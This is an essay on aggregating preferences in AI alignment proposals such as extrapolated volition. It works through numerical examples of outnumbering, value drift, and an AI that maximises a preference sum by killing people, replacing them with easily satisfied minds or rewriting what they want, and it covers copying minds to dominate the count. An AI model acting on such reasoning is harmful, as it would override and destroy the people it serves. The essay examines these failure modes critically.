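Moret first considers an AI that followed only the extrapolated volitions of men. Women's interests would then count only as far as men came to care about them on reflection. Men might come to care about them equally, but few of us would want to rely on that. Moret thinks animals have more to fear from an AI that followed only human volitions, because people already inflict enormous suffering on them in factory farms for the sake of taste. Human projects could also spread wild animals to other planets or create vast numbers of suffering digital minds. If these beings were counted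 too, their wish not to suffer would weigh heavily against such projects.

The outnumbering result also matters for the beings excluded from the sum. If the overlap is −0.5 and only present people have standing, each excluded being loses 1.5 units, and there may be far more of them than of us. If they were counted, their greater numbers would protect them but threaten present people.

Moret would have the AI follow, at each moment, only the wishes of beings that already exist, adding new ones as they come into existence. One reason not to count everyone expected to exist is that an AI could then raise the total by creating easily satisfied minds. In the model, *N* starts at zero and grows, so present people's aims get the resources at first and lose them once later beings are in the majority. This may satisfy people who care only about their own lifetimes, but it only postpones the loss for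 those who care about the next million years.

One objection to the proposal is that many wild animals want to hunt and kill. Moret replies that the victims' wishes would outweigh the predators', since the desire to avoid intense suffering is probably the strongest any sentient being can have. Prey also usually outnumber their predators, which strengthens his reply.

They help Moret less with insects. Earth has about 20 quadrillion ants, or 2.5 million for every human, and a critic objected that human wishes would barely affect the result if every being had equal weight. Moret answered that each being's interests should count in proportion to their strength and to how likely the being is to be sentient. But even if ants are only 10 per cent likely to be sentient, and their interests would be a thousandth as strong as ours, together they would still outweigh humanity by 250 to 1. Moret also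 stressed that an AI would follow what ants would want after reflection, and nobody knows what that is.

In the best-known counterexample to the proposal, we meet an alien civilisation much older and larger than ours, whose members mildly dislike the existence of other species. They will never attack us, because they cooperate badly, none of them cares very much, and defending a planet is easier than invading one. But there are so many of them that their combined dislike outweighs our wish to live. An AI that followed the sum of everyone's wishes would therefore kill us as soon as it learned that the aliens existed.

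The sum can go against us even if the aliens' distaste is very weak. If each human wants to live a million times as strongly as each alien wants us gone, the wishes of 8 billion humans weigh as much as those of 8 quadrillion aliens, and one more alien would tip the sum against us. That civilisation would be very large, but it would have less than a tenth as many members as there are people in Thornley's billion-year future. None of the aliens would bother to act on such a weak distaste, but the AI would act on it for them.

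The same could happen with our descendants instead of aliens. Suppose a religion has ten million followers today, and each of 80 billion later people would mildly prefer that it had died out in our time. The sum would favour ending the religion unless each follower's wish to keep it was more than 8,000 times as strong as each later person's wish to see it gone.

Moret had several replies to the aliens case. He doubted that such conflicts are possible, since a superintelligent AI might find a way to satisfy everyone adequately, and said that if they are possible, we don't know how likely they are. He pointed out that conflict between powerful groups is also a danger for CEV in its original form. Finally, he had argued only that there are strong reasons for his proposal, which other reasons might outweigh.

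The first reply works better for a sum of happiness than for a sum of preferences. If thinking about us merely makes the aliens unhappy, the AI could make sure they never hear of us. But if they want us not to exist, hiding us doesn't satisfy that preference, and our existence still lowers the sum of preferences. The aliens might lose their distaste on reflection, but they might also conclude that the galaxy is better without us.

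His comparison with CEV is partly fair. Another participant in the discussion thought the case was a problem for any attempt to settle the whole future by aggregating a group's values, whoever belongs to the group. A hostile human majority could do to a minority what the aliens do to us. But including more beings whose wishes we don't know adds ways for a hostile majority to arise. Moret later said that the objections had made him less confident that anyone should implement his proposal, all things considered.

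### What a utilitarian can say in reply

A utilitarian can answer that there is nothing to regret if the total is larger. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined happier aliens who might do away with us, and asked a utilitarian who favored the aliens whose side he was on. The economist Tyler Cowen put a version of the case to the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer in Conversations with Tyler's *Peter Singer on Utilitarianism, Influence, and Controversial Ideas* (2023). Singer said he would side with the aliens if they gave full weight to human interests and the world would still be better without us. He felt no particular loyalty to his species over the general good. Singer has also written that it would not in itself be catastrophic, "impartially considered", if some other conscious intelligent life replaced us.

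Singer accepts that we would lose something. When Cowen asked him whether human extinction would matter less if the universe were full of other intelligent beings, Singer said it would be the same loss. In the model, present people's loss also stays the same, at *n*(1 − *s*) units, however many future people there are. Future people's gain, *N*(1 − *s*), grows past it as their number rises. With no overlap and 99 future people for each present person, each present person loses one unit and the 99 future people gain one unit each.

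Someone who wants the largest sum of everyone's utilities therefore has no reason to object to being outnumbered. This reply is less convincing to people who use a sum for other reasons. The builders of an AI, for example, might add up the preferences of everyone alive because this seems a fair way to settle disagreements between them. They haven't committed to maximising a total over all time, and it remains an open question whether they should care more about the total for people alive now than about the larger total.

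Singer's answer also relies on the aliens being happier than we are, which gives him a common measure. When Cowen asked what he would do without one, he said he might not know. That makes it harder to extend his answer to a sum of preferences, where the common scale is in dispute. His answer also doesn't cover the planner who guesses badly, because her total goes down.

Another reply is that people's aims conflict less than the examples suggest. People mostly want things for their own lives, such as good health, friends, interesting work, and children who do well. Someone in 2300 can have these without taking them from anyone alive today, as long as we do not use up or ruin what they need.

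Now suppose nine tenths of a person's utility comes from their own life, which goes equally well whichever shared aims the planner serves, and only one tenth depends on those aims. If the planner serves only future people's shared aims, a present person still has 0.9 of a unit when the groups' shared aims don't overlap at all, and 0.85 when the overlap is −0.5. The sum still favors serving only future people's shared aims, but that choice now affects only a tenth of each person's utility.

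How much this helps depends on the person and on how scarce resources are. A devout believer might care more about the future of the faith than about anything in their own life, and would lose most of what mattered to them. If resources are scarce, people's preferences about their own lives also conflict, since a barrel of oil that heats one house cannot heat another. A very powerful AI might make enough of everything for each person to live well, which would leave mainly the preferences about the world as a whole in conflict.

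Abundance does not help when one person has preferences about someone else's life. The aliens could have everything they need and still want us gone, which would conflict with our wish to go on living.

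## Whether a future shaped by different values is worse, and by whose standard

When a planner spends everything on future people's aims, present people lose and the total rises. Two people can agree on everything that happens and still disagree about whether the result is worse, because they judge it by different standards. The standard might be what people alive now prefer, what everyone who ever lives prefers, or something independent of anyone's preferences.

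### One future, three measures

Barry imagines descendants who are happy with plastic trees. Suppose each of the 8 billion people alive now gets 1 unit of utility if the forests survive and none if they don't. If the forests survive, the 80 billion people who live later will grow up attached to them and get 1 unit each. If the forests don't survive, a different 80 billion will grow up content with plastic trees and better medicine, and get 1.2 units each.

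The future without forests is worse by 8 billion units if we count only present people's preferences. It is better, by 96 billion units to 88 billion, if we count the preferences of everyone who lives in each case. We can't judge it by an independent standard until we say what that standard is. If only happiness has value, the future without forests is better as long as its people are happier. If living nature has value whether or not anyone cares about it, that future could be worse even though nobody living in it would agree.

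All three measures have problems. If we use the preferences of present people, the same future may count as worse today and better in fifty years, because some people will have died and others will have been born. Counting everyone's preferences favours any future whose inhabitants like what they have, and a planner could exploit this by shaping what they want. An independent standard avoids both problems, but we can rely only on our own judgement to find it.

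### Which theories of morality favour which measure

People who disagree about which standard to use often disagree about what moral claims are. Moral realists hold that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. A realist who calls a future worse means that it contains less of what is really good, and accepts that both we and our descendants could be wrong about this. Realism fits best with an independent standard, but a realist might also believe that the only thing good in itself is for people to get what they want, and would then count everyone's preferences.

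Subjectivists hold that what is good depends on someone's attitudes. In the simplest version, when I call a future worse, I am comparing it with what I value, so anyone speaking now judges the future by present people's preferences. Our descendants can truthfully call the same future better, just as a town can be near them and far from us.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article explaining Yudkowsky's proposal, gives a more demanding version. On this view, calling something right means that the speaker's extrapolated volition, the wishes of an idealised version of the speaker, favours it. The answer is fixed for a given person at a given time, so if someone later altered everybody's brains to make them want to murder, murder would still be wrong in the sense we mean now. The standard is still present people's preferences, but as they would be after reflection,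 which may be quite unlike the preferences they have today.

In an ideal-observer theory, the value of an outcome depends on the attitudes of someone who is fully informed and has no personal ties. Such an observer would have no reason to favour people alive at one time over those alive at another, so she would probably count everyone's preferences, much as Sidgwick counted everyone's happiness. This assumes she cares about what people want; if she cared about beauty instead, she would be applying a standard independent of their preferences.

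Philosophers still disagree about whether idealised attitudes deserve any special authority. One objection to giving them that authority compares our attitudes to a watch. We keep a watch's battery charged because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would do no harm. Similarly, if our attitudes make things good, it is unclear why improved attitudes should overrule the ones we have. Reitsma (2026), in *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life*, criticises an account built on idealised agents and argues for a simpler subjectivism. But without some idealisation, a subjectivist has to judge the future by whatever people happen to want now, and history gives us reasons to doubt that this is wise.

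### The argument from moral progress

In a thought experiment that Arbital discusses, the ancient Greeks tell a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to bring about glorious deaths in battle. Any values we fixed in such a system today might look as foolish to later people as that instruction looks to us.

Yudkowsky uses a more recent example, imagining Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but he thinks most of them would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led there. Others would complain that federal law had imposed a few whites' philosophical opinion about race on every state. He asks, "should the past have a veto over the future?", and expects that even a very good future would contain something that horrified us too.

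If white Americans in 1800 had been able to veto future changes in values, they might have blocked changes that we regard as improvements. Our dislike of some future is therefore weak evidence that it is worse. This is a good argument against judging the future by people's immediate reactions, but it is less clear which standard we should use instead.

A sum of the preferences of everyone alive in 1800 would have included enslaved people's wish to be free, which was surely far stronger than most other people's wish to keep them enslaved. Part of what was wrong with the values of 1800 was that living people did not count one another equally, and we can correct that without counting people who are not yet born.

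Someone who believes in progress has to say by what standard other changes are improvements. Our being glad of them isn't enough. In a January 2024 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that nearly anyone who comes to exist with certain values is glad that earlier people did not arrange for different ones. If we accidentally brought about a future full of beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they too would be glad we hadn't interfered.

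Carlsmith thinks we should first ask whether the Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they did not make our values more Greek. A traditional answer is that they would, because if we explained to Aristotle why nobody is by nature someone else's property, he would come to agree. On this view, if he had prevented abolition, he would have made a mistake by his own standards. This defence of progress relies on what present people would prefer after reflection, with Aristotle's generation as the present people. It does not need to count later generations' preferences, but it assumes that Aristotle would have changed his mind, which nobody can check.

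### Change without improvement

As Arbital's article puts it, "Every improvement is a change, but not every change is an improvement". Moral drift is a change in values that is not an improvement by any standard the earlier people would accept on reflection. An AI could not find out what is right by predicting what people will think in a thousand years, because it would influence their views. Even if it did nothing, people might have damaged their own minds by then while trying to improve them.

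A population's values can change without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 1 per cent of a population belongs to a group whose couples raise three children each, while all other couples raise two, and all the children keep their parents' values. The group grows by half in each generation relative to the rest, so after twelve generations, or a little over three centuries, it is the majority. Its values have become the majority's because its members had more children, regardless of whether those values are wise or foolish.

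Hanson expects large changes in values with or without AI. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), he argues that humans are culturally very plastic and that cultures have changed greatly over the last hundred thousand years, at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. He thinks this pace will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If so, our descendants will soon have values very different from ours, perhaps while some of us are still alive. According to Carlsmith, Hanson also thinks that competition, accident and economic change have altered values much more than reflection has.

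Hanson does not conclude that we should stop the change. He thinks most people in the past would have voted against most later changes if they had foreseen them. If long-term change has been good on the whole, he says, that is partly because most people did not know what was coming.

Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the Greeks would be by our values on reflection. But if Hanson is right about the Greeks, his position is hard to defend. He would have us leave the future's values alone, as we are glad the Greeks did, and the resulting future would horrify us even after full reflection. Carlsmith asks why we should call that future good. Someone who counts everyone's preferences could answer that later people will like it, and a realist could answer that even our reflective judgement may be mistaken. A subjectivist who judges by present people's reflective preferences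 can give neither answer.

### Telling progress from drift

Arbital suggests looking for changes that would come from learning new facts, considering more arguments or understanding ourselves better. Someone who opposes letting women study medicine because he thinks it will ruin their health has a reason to change his mind when he learns that it won't. The article's example of self-knowledge is a man who campaigns to outlaw green shoes, believing he acts out of goodness. If he saw a printout of his emotions, he would find a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and he might drop the campaign. When values change because a group with large families grows, the change doesn't come from any of these sources.

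New facts are the least controversial of the three, but they can correct only values that rest on beliefs about the world. A Greek who admires courage in battle more than a long life may not be wrong about any fact.

It is harder to say which arguments people should consider. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hasn't read it will think it corrupts people, but after reading it he will think it showed him the truth. We might distrust any influence that could persuade people of any view at all. But people come to love their families and home towns in much this way. They would have loved others if they had grown up elsewhere, yet few would give up these attachments for that reason.

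Self-knowledge also doesn't settle which of a person's conflicting feelings and values should prevail. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people, but his real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky would not count it as part of Fred's extrapolated volition. This seems right for Fred, but the same procedure would make another man more ruthless if he were ashamed of his pity and hoped to grow out of it.

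When values change over many generations, we also have to decide whose reflection matters. Each generation might, after careful thought, approve of the small changes the next one makes, even though the first would reject the values of the fiftieth after fully understanding them. The overall change counts as progress if each generation only has to approve of the next step, but as drift if the first generation has to approve of the whole change. People who already trust later generations will be drawn to the first rule, while those who want to protect present people's values will prefer the second.

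The test is therefore not neutral, although people with very different values might still accept it. Arbital compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but agree that experiments should settle it. The comparison is most convincing if moral realism is true, because an electron has a mass whatever the scientists believe. The article also notes that agreement is easier while nobody has seen the answer. In one of Yudkowsky's thought experiments, unusually careful programmers from al-Qaeda build a superintelligence. They accept a procedure that extrapolates all of humanity's wishes because they expect enough reflection to lead everyone to Islam, while other people accept it because they expect it to lead everyone to a different view.

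### Evidence on how values change

Psychologists have found a similar expectation in ordinary people. Rogers, Moore and Norton (2017), in *The Belief in a Favorable Future*, asked 254 Americans for their views on nine subjects, including abortion, climate change, Donald Trump and soft drinks, and how they expected opinion to change. Depending on the subject, between 64 and 91 per cent expected opinion to move towards their own view. Of those who wanted abortion to be easier to get, 91 per cent expected more Americans to agree with them in twenty years, compared with 47 per cent of those who wanted it to be harder to get.

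In a second study, of 602 people, Trump's supporters guessed that 49 per cent of the participants supported him and that 57 per cent would do so a year later. His opponents guessed 37 per cent and expected a fall to 29 per cent. In a study of 824 people in China, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, participants predicted whether their country would be mostly left, right or centre in twenty years. Overall, 62 per cent predicted their own position, compared with about 33 per cent expected by chance, although the effect was not statistically significant in the Netherlands.

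People expected more agreement when they thought their view was objective. Researchers asked participants to write about why a sensible person might prefer a particular phone system. Some wrote about the system they preferred themselves, and others wrote about its rival. In the first group, 85 per cent expected their favourite to be more popular in five years, compared with 70 per cent in the second.

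These studies cover at most twenty years, and a person who expects others to come to agree with her may be right. But the studies suggest that a planner who forecasts later people's values will tend to predict that they share her own, especially when she is most sure of them. They also suggest that a plan to follow everyone's reflective wishes can appeal to people who disagree about almost everything because each expects the others to agree with her after reflection.

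Values can change a great deal within one lifetime. According to Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021), only 4 per cent of American adults approved of marriage between Black and White people in 1958. The Supreme Court legalised such marriages nationwide in 1967, and a year later 20 per cent approved. Approval first passed half in 1997, at 64 per cent, and reached 94 per cent in 2021. In the South, it rose from 33 per cent in 1991 to 93 per cent in 2021.

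The comparison between values and height does not fit the survey very well, since adults do not grow taller. In 2021, 91 per cent of people aged fifty or over approved. They had been about twenty or older in 1991, when no age group's approval was above 64 per cent. Immigration and deaths could account for only a little of the difference, so many people must have changed their answer as adults.

We cannot tell from Gallup's figures why Americans changed their minds about interracial marriage. Some may have lost false beliefs about race or got to know couples they had disapproved of in the abstract, which would count as learning new facts. Others may have adjusted to the law or to what their neighbours thought. Gallup also describes the shift as one of the largest in its history, so most other values have probably changed less. Even so, someone in 1958 who used public opinion to predict what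 Americans would want sixty years later would have been badly wrong on this issue.

### Whether reflection would bring people together

If people's values would converge on reflection, it would matter much less whose values shaped the future. In *An even deeper atheism*, another essay from January 2024, Carlsmith doubts that we can assume they would converge. He starts from Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile, meaning that a powerful AI that pursued all but one of our values could produce a worthless future. An AI with no concept of boredom, for example, might replay a single best experience for ever.

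Carlsmith notes that some of his friends would be content with such a future. If they would still be content after reflection, then by Yudkowsky's standard they are as dangerous as a misaligned AI. Carlsmith also compares classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, with negative utilitarians, who want only to prevent suffering. Both would treat a sick child and oppose torture, but given control of everything, the classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarian would prefer it empty.

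Two groups might agree about nine in ten of the choices they face today, yet their aims might have almost no overlap if one group could decide how to use everything there is. Carlsmith calls the idea that people would converge a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". When we reason badly about the world, our predictions fail and we can correct ourselves, but if realism about values is false, nothing corrects our values in the same way. Humans start out more similar to each other than to AIs, though he does not claim to know how much similarity is enough. He thinks a great many people would do far better with such power than an AI that wanted only paperclips. He also suspects the trouble comes largely from imagining anyone with that much power, and that a balance of power protects us from one another's values today.

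A commenter objected that if adding people with different values makes our situation worse, then ordinary population growth must be bad for us. Growth reduces each person's share of power, yet few of us would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. Hanson similarly says in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* that such arguments prove too much, because they would count against any descendants who differ from us.

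The population example is a good reply to someone who fears any neighbour with different values, because people who trade and live under common laws can benefit from each other without sharing aims. It is weaker when a single ranking determines how all resources are used, as in the outnumbering model, because the larger group can then get everything without trading.

### Whether it is arbitrary to prefer our own values

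In *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, Barnett argued in April 2024 that favouring human values over those of AIs is largely arbitrary from an impartial point of view. He expects advanced AIs to be conscious and to share many of our moral concepts, even if their aims differ from ours. He strongly disagrees with the values of many living people but still respects their autonomy, and he would treat AIs the same way. He would be as happy to give AIs some control of the future as human children, who won't share his exact values either.

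*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that, for a total utilitarian who cares about preferences, it doesn't matter much in itself whether AIs want what humans want, provided that they get what they want and are moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter for their own sake. The same reasoning applies to our descendants. If everyone's satisfied preferences count equally, a future of people with strange values is no worse than a future of equally contented people with our values.

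One critic answered that even a total utilitarian should prefer humans to be in charge, because we know that some humans are total utilitarians and we don't know what the AIs would value. Barnett asked whether the critic would worry equally about the next generation of humans, whose values we don't know either. The critic can reply that children learn many of their values from us, which is a good reason to trust the next generation but a much weaker reason to trust people living thousands of years from now.

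A subjectivist can object that judging the future by what we value is not arbitrary, because valuing something partly means preferring futures that contain it. Barnett himself says that morality can be whatever we want it to be, and that he chooses to give substantial weight to people who already exist. Someone could defend choosing to give extra weight to human values in the same way.

His comparison with children also depends on how different their values might be. Carlsmith remarks that liberal tolerance has always had limits, and that it is reasonable to fear a man who likes murder when he gains power. Most parents accept that their children will vote differently, marry people they wouldn't have chosen and give up their religion, but they would feel differently if they learned that their grandchildren would enjoy cruelty. The victims' preferences would count against such a future. But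 if the cruelty had no victims, as when people enjoy watching realistic scenes of torture, a sum of satisfied preferences would count their enjoyment as a gain.

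## When the aggregate can decide who will exist and what they want

In May 2007, someone posting as DanielLC on Felicifia, an online community of utilitarians, asked whether it wouldn't be much easier to change people's preferences to match the universe than to change the universe to match their preferences. We don't know what people in 2300 will want, but our choices help determine who they will be and how they will grow up. A planner with enough power could choose their preferences instead of guessing them.

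### Replacing people who are hard to please

In *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem*, Wei Dai turned DanielLC's question into a formula for a superintelligent AI. The AI ranks each possible history of the world, w, by

U(w) = u₁(w) + u₂(w) + …

with one term for everyone who exists at any time in that history. This is direct inclusion in its purest form. Dai pointed out that an AI maximising U might kill everyone now alive and create new people whose preferences are easier to satisfy.

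Suppose ten people share all the available resources, and each rates the resulting history at 6, for a total of 60. The AI could instead kill them and use the resources for ten new people who want only a warm room and who each rate their history at 10. The original ten still count in the sum because they were alive for part of this history, and each rates a history in which the AI kills them at −3. The total is 100 − 30 = 70, which is higher than 60. If the same resources can support a hundred of the new people, the total is 1,000 − 30 = 970.

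The AI has a reason to kill the ten only because they use resources. If it could add the hundred new people and leave the ten as they are, the total would be 1,060. But each of the ten contributes 6 units alive and −3 dead, so killing one lowers the total by 9 units. The AI more than makes up that loss whenever the freed resources would support even one more person at 10 units.

In this example, the ten lose because the AI controls how many terms the sum has and what goes into each. Nobody is hostile or mistaken. The new people bear the ten no ill will and may never hear of them, and the AI knows exactly what the new people want because it designed them. By contrast, the hostile aliens outvoted us because they wanted us gone, and the planner did harm because she misjudged what later people would want.

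A planner who wants to maximize the expected total has more reason to replace ordinary people when their preferences are hard to predict. Suppose each ordinary descendant has a 60 per cent chance of rating the future at 10 and a 40 per cent chance of rating it at 0. The expected rating is 6, while a person designed to want a warm room is certain to rate it at 10. Each replacement therefore raises the expected total by 4.

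Harsanyi's theorem doesn't support any of this, because it compares outcomes that contain the same people. Adding the same constant to everyone's utilities doesn't change the ranking when the list of people is fixed, but it can when the list varies. If we subtract 7 from every utility in the example, leaving the ten alone gives a total of −10, replacing them with ten new people gives −70, and replacing them with a hundred gives 200. The AI would no longer replace them one for one, but it would still replace them with a hundred. Putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't remove the problem, since someone who wants only a warm room can easily reach 1.

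Philosophers met this problem much earlier, in arguments about eating meat. In 1896 Leslie Stephen wrote that "The pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon", because without that demand there would be no pigs. Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, calls this the replaceability argument. If a farmer kills one happy animal and breeds another that is just as happy, total happiness stays the same. Singer notes that the argument applies equally to humans at a similar mental level. He imagines parents who have each child cloned so that the clone, which has the mind of a contented infant, can later be killed for its organs. Stephen's reasoning would imply that the clones have the strongest interest in the demand for organs, because without it they would not exist.

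Singer hoped that preference utilitarianism would at least protect people who want to go on living. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, reviewing the first edition of Singer's *Practical Ethics*, replied that it would not. If other people's preferences can outweigh someone's desire to live, he asked, why can't new preferences created for the purpose? In the plain sum they can, even though the example already counts the ten people's desire to live, which is the main reason killing each of them lowers the total by 9 units.

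### Changing what people want

The AI could also leave the ten alive and rewrite their preferences so that they are perfectly content with the world as it is. If the sum counts only their new preferences, the total rises from 60 to 100, a better result than killing them and creating ten others. Counting their earlier preferences too would make little difference. Suppose they live a tenth of their lives before the change and, during that time, would rate the altered history at 2. Weighting each set of preferences by how long they hold it gives 9.2 units each, or 92 in all.

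Zinke argues in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that it sometimes seems morally right to satisfy people by changing their preferences. For example, a man who pines for a woman who left him years ago may do better to stop wanting her back than to get her back. One commenter on Dai's post mentioned the long tradition of advice to enjoy life as we find it, and thought there were probably strong limits to how far an AI could persuade us. Another replied that the AI would alter us physically instead. A third had seen many books on resisting short-term temptations but far fewer on being satisfied with poverty. People seem to welcome only some changes to their preferences, but U does not reflect this difference once a change has happened.

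The same problem affects value learning, an approach in which an AI system works out what people want and then pursues it. An AI whose goal is to give people whatever they want keeps that goal when it changes what they want. The common argument that a capable agent will protect its own goals, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, therefore gives no reason to expect the AI to leave people's wants alone. Similarly, someone who aims to wear the latest fashions has no reason to resist a change in fashion and some reason to steer fashion towards the clothes he already owns.

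An AI that does anything useful will influence people's values, so we can't forbid all such influence without forbidding useful AI. Chess programs, for example, have already changed how people think about chess. We could forbid particular methods, such as lies, terror and addictive drugs. This would prevent the crudest changes, but schools, stories and fashions also shape values, and an AI that helped to run a society would have to favour some of these over others.

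Another option is to have the AI serve the values people held just before it was built, which would at least be well documented. But those people will have no experience of things like copying minds into computers, and little of redesigning their children's genes. Their opinions about both would be naive, and later generations would have to live by them. Averaging people's values over a long period only delays the effect of an AI changing those values. If an AI converted everyone to a new view tomorrow, a fifty-year average would be halfway to that view in twenty-five years and all the way there in fifty.

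### Copying people to win the count

A person with very demanding preferences can also dominate a sum by becoming many people. One objection to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a story set in 2045, in which a villain called Dr Evil learns that a rival group is about to switch on an AI that will give equal weight to everyone's extrapolated volition. He can't build his own AI in time, so he makes a trillion copies of his mind on a computer. He gives each copy a slightly different experience so that it will count as a separate person, and compresses them to fit his storage. If the rest of humanity numbers 8 billion, it now has less than 1 per cent of the weight.

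The AI creates people who want a warm room because each contented person adds to the total. Dr Evil creates his copies to change which outcome has the highest total, even though the copies may be impossible to please. He is outside the AI and has understood its rule. His trick might fail against CEV itself, which needs more than a majority, but it works against any rule that settles disagreements by counting how many people are on each side.

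Counting very similar minds as roughly one would limit Dr Evil's influence, but ordinary people who agree with one another are also similar. The rule would therefore shrink the influence of any large majority and give a tiny sect nearly as much weight as a major political party. We could instead count only people alive at some earlier date, but that would favour whichever groups had grown fastest before then. It is hard to say why a group's growth through large families over several centuries is legitimate and Dr Evil's equivalent growth in a week is not.

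We could also count every human mind that might have existed, which would make copying pointless. But someone would then have to define which possible minds are human, and they could choose the definition that gave the result they wanted. Another suggestion is that the AI should commit in advance to destroying the copies of anyone who copies themselves, since the threat would deter people and so raise utility. But if Dr Evil already has 99 per cent of the weight, a sum of everyone's utilities would not favour the threat.

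A utilitarian might deny that anything has gone wrong, because if a trillion conscious beings really want something, it matters that they get it. But a utilitarian could still have had good reason to stop Dr Evil from making the copies, since the copies made everyone else's aims much less likely to prevail and may never be satisfied themselves.

*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) surveys ways people could bias an AI that follows society's combined values. Baum calls an action a manipulation if it changes those values in a way that suits whoever takes the action. He sorts manipulations by what they affect and by whether they happen during the system's design or its use.

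| What changes | During design | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Who has standing | Give standing only to allies | Kill rivals |
| What values the system measures | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals |
| How the system combines them | Gerrymander | None listed |

How much a group gains by killing its rivals depends on the rule. Dai's formula still counts the dead, so each killing lowers the total. Many proposals count only people who are alive when the AI measures preferences, so the victims' wishes no longer count. Suppose six of the ten people want pasture, four want forest, and all care equally. If the four kill three of the six, forest wins by four to three. Baum imagines one country that spends its money on an AI designed to serve all living humans, and another that spends its money on weapons. The second country kills everyone in the first, and the AI then serves the survivors.

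Past killings also affect the aggregate. Baum argues that without the genocide of Indigenous peoples there would be many more Indigenous people today, and that they tend to place more moral value on non-humans and future generations. Under indirect inclusion, how much future people count therefore depends partly on who won earlier wars. Baum thinks an AI that didn't adjust for this would in effect accept that might makes right.

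Governments have tried to influence who will be born. Baum mentions Israel's fertility policy, which aims partly to maintain a Jewish majority, and the forced sterilisation of minorities in many countries. If AI systems had standing, copying software onto new hardware could change who exists much faster. Mass-produced minds would also be easy to manipulate, because one successful attack could change the values of all of them.

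By Baum's definition some manipulations are good, such as teaching ethics or campaigning for women's right to vote, so the designers need a standard for telling good manipulations from bad ones. They can't take it from society's combined values, because the manipulations partly determine those values. One of his suggestions is an AI that mainly maximises how well lives feel to those who live them, and follows people's values where this would make lives feel only slightly worse. Such an AI could refuse a trillion copies who demanded something cruel. But it might still replace the ten people, because happier beings would raise the total. Baum notes that someone could also manipulate this standard by changing how much happiness beings can feel.

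### Four repairs on the same numbers

The table shows how the AI's options for the original ten people score under the plain sum and four modified rules. It assumes that each of the ten, judging by their current preferences, would give a rating of 2 to a history in which the AI rewrites them.

| Option | Plain sum | Count only necessary people | Count only frustration | Respect global preferences | Subtract 50 per killing |
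|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the ten as they are | 60 | 60 | −40 | 60 | 60 |
| Rewrite their preferences | 100 | 100 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Kill them and create ten people | 70 | −30 | −130 | 70 | −430 |
| Kill them and create a hundred | 970 | −30 | −130 | 970 | 470 |

If the sum counts only necessary people, creating someone adds nothing to it. The AI then has no reason to kill the ten, however many people could replace them. It still has a reason to rewrite their preferences, since the ten exist either way.

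This rule also leaves out the misery of people whom a policy would create. Suppose a policy would raise each of the ten from 6 to 7 but would also create a hundred people who would rate their own lives at −10. Under the rule, the policy scores 70 and doing nothing scores 60, so the policy ranks higher. Singer uses the name "prior existence view" for the view that only necessary people count, and he rejects it partly because of the non-identity problem.

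### Counting only frustrated preferences

Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, argues that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference at all. On this view, which he calls antifrustrationism, what matters is that no preference goes unsatisfied. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* quotes his summary: "We don’t do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences".

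If 10 is the rating of someone whose preferences are all satisfied, we can apply Fehige's view to the example by subtracting 10 from every rating. Each of the ten now scores −4, a murdered person scores −13, and a new person who has a warm room and wants nothing else scores 0. Killing the ten gives a total of −130 whether the AI then creates ten such people, a hundred or none, so creating new people cannot compensate for killing the old ones.

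This view has serious drawbacks. A world in which nobody ever lived scores 0, and no other world can score higher. A world full of happy people scores below 0 if one of them has a single unsatisfied wish. The view can even favour killing the ten, if they would otherwise have children and grandchildren with ordinary lives. Each descendant adds another −4, so once there are twenty-three, letting the ten live gives −132, slightly worse than the −130 from killing them.

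The view also allows a planner to design later generations. If people will exist in 2300 in any case, those who want only a warm room score 0 and those with ordinary ambitions score below 0, so under this view the planner should make sure that people in 2300 want very little. Rewriting the ten is the best option in the table for the same reason.

Singer answered Hart with a similar idea, a moral ledger in which creating a preference enters a debit and satisfying it only cancels that debit. Similarly, we don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water. The ledger also explains the asymmetry between creating miserable people and creating happy ones, because a miserable child would leave debits that nobody can cancel, while a happy child would leave the ledger roughly where it was.

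Singer saw that even the best life leaves a small debit of unsatisfied desires, so the ledger alone implies that it would have been better if none of us had been born. He asks us to compare a universe without conscious life to one with several billion people who enjoy love, meaningful work and great music but can't satisfy all their desires. The second seems obviously better to him, so he adds a kind of value that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, which might include pleasure, knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty.

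This again allows replacement to produce the higher total. Suppose each rich and rewarding life adds 5 units of independent value. Leaving the ten alone now gives −40 + 50, or 10. Killing them and creating *n* people with equally rich lives and no unsatisfied preferences gives −130 + 5*n*, assuming the ten lose all the independent value of their own lives. The second total is higher if there are at least twenty-nine new people. In a reply to his critics published by the National Humanities Center (2011), Singer agreed that credits can outweigh debits. He claimed only that creating one person does not make up for killing another whose life would have been as good.

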